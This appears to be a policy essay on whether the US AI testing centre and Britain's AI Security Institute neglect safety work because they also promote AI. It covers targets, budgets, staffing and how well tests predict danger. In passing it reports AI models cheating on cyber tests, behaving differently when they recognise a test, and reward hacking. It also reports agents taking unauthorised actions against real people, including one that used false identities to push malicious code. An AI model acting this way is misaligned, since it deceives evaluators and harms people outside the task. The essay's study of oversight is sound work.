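South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Trust*, in force since January 2026, aims both to protect people's rights and to strengthen the country's competitiveness. It requires the Ministry of Science and ICT to plan support for the AI industry, including data centres, and to enforce companies' safety and transparency duties. The ministry can investigate violations, order companies to stop them and fine them up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The act also provides for an AI safety institute, but the minister who oversees its work is also responsible for developing the industry.

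Japan's 2025 AI law leans further towards promotion. It created a headquarters of government ministers, led by the prime minister, to draw up a national plan for developing and using AI. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the law sets no fines for ignoring the advice.

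## Would promotion measures crowd out AI safety work?

Nobody appears to have measured whether officials neglect AI safety when they, or the ministers above them, must also promote AI. Governments set up the first institutes for testing AI models only in 2023, and there are too few for a statistical comparison like Carrigan's of American agencies. A more practical approach is to check each condition of the multitask problem. Promotion measures can crowd out safety work if somebody counts and rewards promotion results, if the two missions compete for the same resources, and if safety is harder to measure than promotion.

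The table rates these conditions for the US testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A condition is "shown" if public documents establish it, "plausible" if indirect evidence supports it, and "unknown" if there is little evidence either way.

| Condition | US centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| The government counts promotion results | Shown | Shown |
| It rewards them | Plausible | Unknown |
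| Both missions use the same staff | Shown | Shown, on a small scale |
| Both missions use the same computing time | Unknown | Unknown |
| Both missions need the same leaders' attention | Shown | Shown |
| Important safety work is harder to measure | Shown | Shown |
| Careers depend on the counted results | Unknown | Unknown |

### Counting and rewarding promotion

Britain has a target for computing capacity, and the EU has one for business adoption of AI. In the United States, NIST's March 2026 presentation lists measuring how much AI raises productivity among the institute's tasks. It also mentions agreements that give the centre access to private data for tracking the spread of AI.

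Rewards are harder to find. NIST's budget request for the centre suggests that promising faster adoption helps to win funding, but NIST did not have to show that the centre's earlier work had increased adoption. An agency funded this way has a reason to promise faster adoption, but it has a reason to deliver it only if somebody checks the results.

### Shared staff, computers and leaders

The US centre's evaluators were due to work on adoption as well as security. In March 2026 NIST was organising workshops on what prevents healthcare, finance and education from adopting AI, and it wanted to use them to plan evaluation projects by the centre that would lower those barriers. In Britain, AISI and the government's Future of Work Unit carried out a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity, which AISI published in February 2026. Such projects use staff who could otherwise test for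 dangers, but one pilot among dozens of safety projects is a small diversion.

A tester short of computing time could underestimate a model. AISI reported in 2026 that standard tests limit how much computing an AI agent (a system that works through many steps on its own) can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. How either body divides its computing between promotion and safety is not public.

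Leaders' attention is easier to trace. Lutnick and NIST's director both divide their time between the US centre and promotional work. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, according to a December 2025 UK government announcement. These people have limited time, but their dual roles can also help safety, because an adviser who knows the test results can take them straight to the prime minister.

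### What builds a career in AI testing

There is little public evidence about what earns staff a promotion at either body. Whatever the official criteria, short tenures at the top of the US centre may discourage long projects, because a director who expects to stay for a few months gains little from a year-long study. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reports that Chris Fall's departure left the centre without a permanent head.

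Outside employers may influence what AISI's researchers work on more than their superiors do. AISI said in early 2024 that it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, so people do move between companies, universities and the institute. Researchers at those companies and universities can read a study of the flaws in AI tests and judge its author by it. Such research could therefore be what builds a reputation, even if no government target includes it. This motive depends on permission to publish, so an order to keep findings secret would weaken it even if the budget and staff stayed the same.

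### Ranking safety work by how easily people can measure it

Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reported that AISI, which he directs, had tested more than 30 advanced models. He also reported that in an exercise with the company Grey Swan, participants who tried to make AI agents misbehave had found 62,000 vulnerabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

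The table runs from the work that is easiest to measure to the work that is hardest.

| Safety work | What overseers can count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Completing tests | Models tested or reports published | Whether the tests would catch a dangerous model |
| Finding flaws | Vulnerabilities | How serious they are and whether anyone fixed them |
| Reporting incidents | Reports | Incidents that nobody noticed |
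| Studying what tests miss | Research papers | Whether later tests improve |
| Avoiding disasters | Nothing | Disasters that would otherwise have happened |

Only the first count rises reliably when staff do more work. A tester may find more flaws because the staff got better or the models got worse. Incident reports are harder to interpret, since an institute that monitors its tests closely will report more incidents than one that doesn't. Years without a disaster are weak evidence of a tester's care because disasters are rare, and the same is true for any agency that guards against rare events.

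Promotion figures have a similar weakness. A company might have built its data centre without any help from the government, and nobody can easily tell how much an AI office contributed to adoption. Unlike preventing a disaster, though, promotion gives a minister something to announce, such as the opening of a data centre, even if it would have been built anyway.

### How well tests predict danger

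Counting tests is a poor measure of safety work at present because tests do not reliably predict how models behave after release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the real world. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability their designers intended, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. For example, people can get round some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

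*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most assessments examine a single model in isolation rather than several interacting systems, and that few involve a representative number of human participants. The US centre has found that security tests often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt, so it built a system that searches for better attacks. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber capability. A high score may therefore reflect cheating instead of the skill the test was meant to measure.

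Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured part of the gap at OpenAI. The company's existing tests for banned content reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model, these tests predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

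They instead took real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Counting misbehaviour in these replies gave the right direction 92% of the time on the same comparison. One reason may be that models sometimes recognise an artificial test and behave differently, which happened far less often with real conversations.

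The new method still made large errors. It predicted that a form of cheating called calculator hacking would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. Many rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to improve on.

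Research like this can make a neglected task easier to reward. An overseer could compare a tester's forecasts with what happened after release and judge the tester on accuracy rather than on how many tests they ran. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions, so outside testers could try the method without a company's private records. To check their forecasts, they would still need the company to disclose what happened after release. The method also works only for misbehaviour common enough to count, which excludes the worst disasters.

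### When a target for tests rules out research

A team that does no promotion can still have a multitask problem if its overseers count only part of its safety work. Suppose a testing team has 100 staff-days a year. Testing a model before release takes 10 days, and a study of what these tests miss takes 60. The overseers count the tests but not the study.

| Target for tests | Days spent on tests | Days left | Can the team do the study? |
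|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 20 | No |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | No |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | Yes |

The fifth test takes only 10 days, but the team has to give up the whole study to run it. Everyone works full time on safety in all three cases, so an overseer who checked only the team's hours and total safety spending would see no difference.

The study is worth giving up four tests only if it improves the remaining tests enough. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw and the current tests catch half of these flaws. A team that tests eight models a year will find 0.8 flaws on average over two years. If it does the study first, it can test four models in the first year and eight in the second. It will then find 1.08 flaws on average if the study raises the share caught to 90%, but only 0.72 if the study raises it to 60%. Over the two years, the team will find more flaws with the study than without it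 if the improved tests catch more than two thirds of them.

The overseers would struggle to learn which plan was better. They would see 16 tests under one plan and 12 under the other, but the difference in flaws found would be smaller than one and could easily be due to luck. They also would not know about the flaws that both sets of tests had missed.

NIST's proposed target for the US centre would not necessarily crowd out safety work, because NIST also requested more money. Its budget request implies about $3.4 million for each report in 2027 with the increase and about $2.8 million without it, so the larger budget would leave more room for other work at first. If the budgets then stayed the same, the planned rise to 12 reports a year by 2029 would remove this advantage, leaving about $2.2 million per report with or without the increase.

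According to the request, the money would also let NIST improve its testing methods. The request includes five posts for AI research scientists. These scientists could study what tests miss, but only if managers did not assign them to work on the reports whenever a target was at risk.

Tests and research can also help each other. AISI found the cheating in its own evaluations, so the tests that were counted also supplied the material for a study of their weaknesses. AISI has also released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough. If such tools cut the time for a test from ten days to five, the team in the example could complete eight tests and the study, unless the overseers doubled the target in response.

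### The order to stop publishing

The Trump administration reportedly told the US centre in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). This is the clearest sign of trouble at the centre, but it does not fit the popular claim that agencies put measured goals first, because published reports were the only output that NIST had proposed to count. The centre's superiors were willing to give up this measure, which suggests that it had little influence on them.

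Promotion could explain the order, since a report of a dangerous flaw may embarrass an American company, but national security is at least as plausible an explanation. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) points out that the reported order closely followed the president's executive order of 2 June, which told other agencies to set up a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. Publishing what a model can do to a computer network could help attackers, so secrecy may sometimes be a safety measure.

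The centre's later publications fit both explanations. The assessment it published with AISI in July, like its assessment of GLM-5.2, covered a Chinese model. That model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. Such reports help American companies compete, and they also reveal little about the weaknesses of American models.

Other documents remain secret too. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement between the two. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the centre's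 staff have moved from safety to promotion or have continued the same tests in private.

The centre's small budget and staff departures are also ambiguous evidence of crowding out. ABC News mentions departures without saying how many people left or why. An agency this small will leave safety research undone even if nobody there works on promotion. Showing crowding out would require records of how staff divided their time before and after promotion became a more important goal.

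AISI provides some evidence that research without an obvious measure can survive. Besides its study of cheating, it has examined whether testers can detect models that hide their abilities and whether models would sabotage safety research. But AISI has both a much larger budget and a narrower mission than the US centre, so the comparison cannot show which difference protects the research.

### Safety testing as a service to industry

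Promotion and safety may help each other. Budd argued that the centre's published findings strengthen American competitiveness because other researchers can build on them. He added that its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe products. The UK government (2025) gave building trust as one reason for publishing AISI's results. According to ABC News, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, so at least one large developer sees some benefit in official testing.

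This argument is persuasive for risks that customers bear themselves. A hospital considering an AI system wants to know whether the system will leak patients' records, and an official test may reassure the hospital. It has less reason to ask whether a later model from the same company could escape human control, because most of the harm would fall on others. A department that valued safety only as a means to adoption would probably fund tests for data leaks and neglect tests for loss of control.

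Tasks are complements when doing one makes the other easier for staff, and a task can benefit the department without doing this. Evaluators who measure how well a model writes software can use the results both to advise businesses and to assess the risk of cyberattacks, so these tasks are partly complements. But a workshop on AI adoption in schools does little to help anyone study how models deceive their testers.

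### Staff who would do the research anyway

People who join a safety institute may care more about the work than about any target. Beaumont describes AISI's staff as experts who answered a call to help the world manage AI safely. A director's praise is weak evidence of his staff's motives, but the projects he lists are more informative, because some of them don't add to the number of models tested. These include new statistical methods for checking how reliably evaluators grade models, and a way to track early signs that AI systems could copy themselves.

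Motivated staff can protect such research only while they control some of their time. In the example with 100 staff-days, a target of eight tests leaves 20 days, however much the team wants to do the study. A strong reward for other work can also displace the most unrewarded work among staff who already do it, as when factory workers' quality fell after they were offered a bonus for quantity. A government that has recruited dedicated testers therefore has more reason to keep its targets modest.

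### What a visible incident changes

An incident can make safety the most closely watched goal. In AISI's cybersecurity test of July 2026, the agents had open access to the internet. One invented false identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into public software, but failed. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

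AISI then restricted internet access, began introducing live monitoring of its tests, and audited past tests for similar behaviour. By late September it had published an evaluation of whether another model, GPT-6 Astra, would attempt the same kind of attack in a simulation. The safety of the tests had received too little attention, but it became a priority within weeks. AISI does not say that targets or a heavy workload caused the earlier delay, so the case is not evidence of crowding out. It does show that an institute inside a department that promotes AI can publicly report its own embarrassing failure.

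Incidents have also influenced the White House. The voluntary accord of September 2026 followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. But this kind of attention tends to go to failures people have already seen. Finding a danger that has not yet caused an incident still depends on researchers who look for it without being asked.

### Access, expertise and money

A tester that also helps industry may gain access to companies more easily. NIST's presentation describes agreements that give the US centre privileged access to models before and after release, and waive the usual terms of service so that staff can look for security weaknesses. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that the centre is well placed to bring expertise on advanced AI into government, develop standards and track the technology, but lacks the money to do so properly.

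AISI's experience suggests that an institute can get access without a duty to promote companies. Beaumont says that developers keep working with AISI because its tests are rigorous and reproducible. The EU's AI Office can demand information by law. Promotion may matter more for the US centre, which has neither legal powers over developers nor AISI's budget. But a tester that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid tests they would dislike.

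Critics of the US centre's position worry more about political interference than about how its staff divide their time. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out AI policy. Her concern would remain even if the centre stopped all promotional work, because the president could still influence a body that only tested for dangers.

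The strongest practical argument for the combined role is that it could bring the centre more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $28 million if Congress granted the increase that NIST had requested on promotional grounds. Kratsios, the White House's science director, told a House hearing that the centre could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). Congress was still working on the budget in June.

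Suppose Congress granted the increase and the centre had previously spent its whole budget on safety. Safety spending would fall only if promotion took more than $17 million of the new $28 million budget, or about 61%. If promotion took half, safety's share of the budget would shrink, but spending on it would still rise from $11 million to $14 million.
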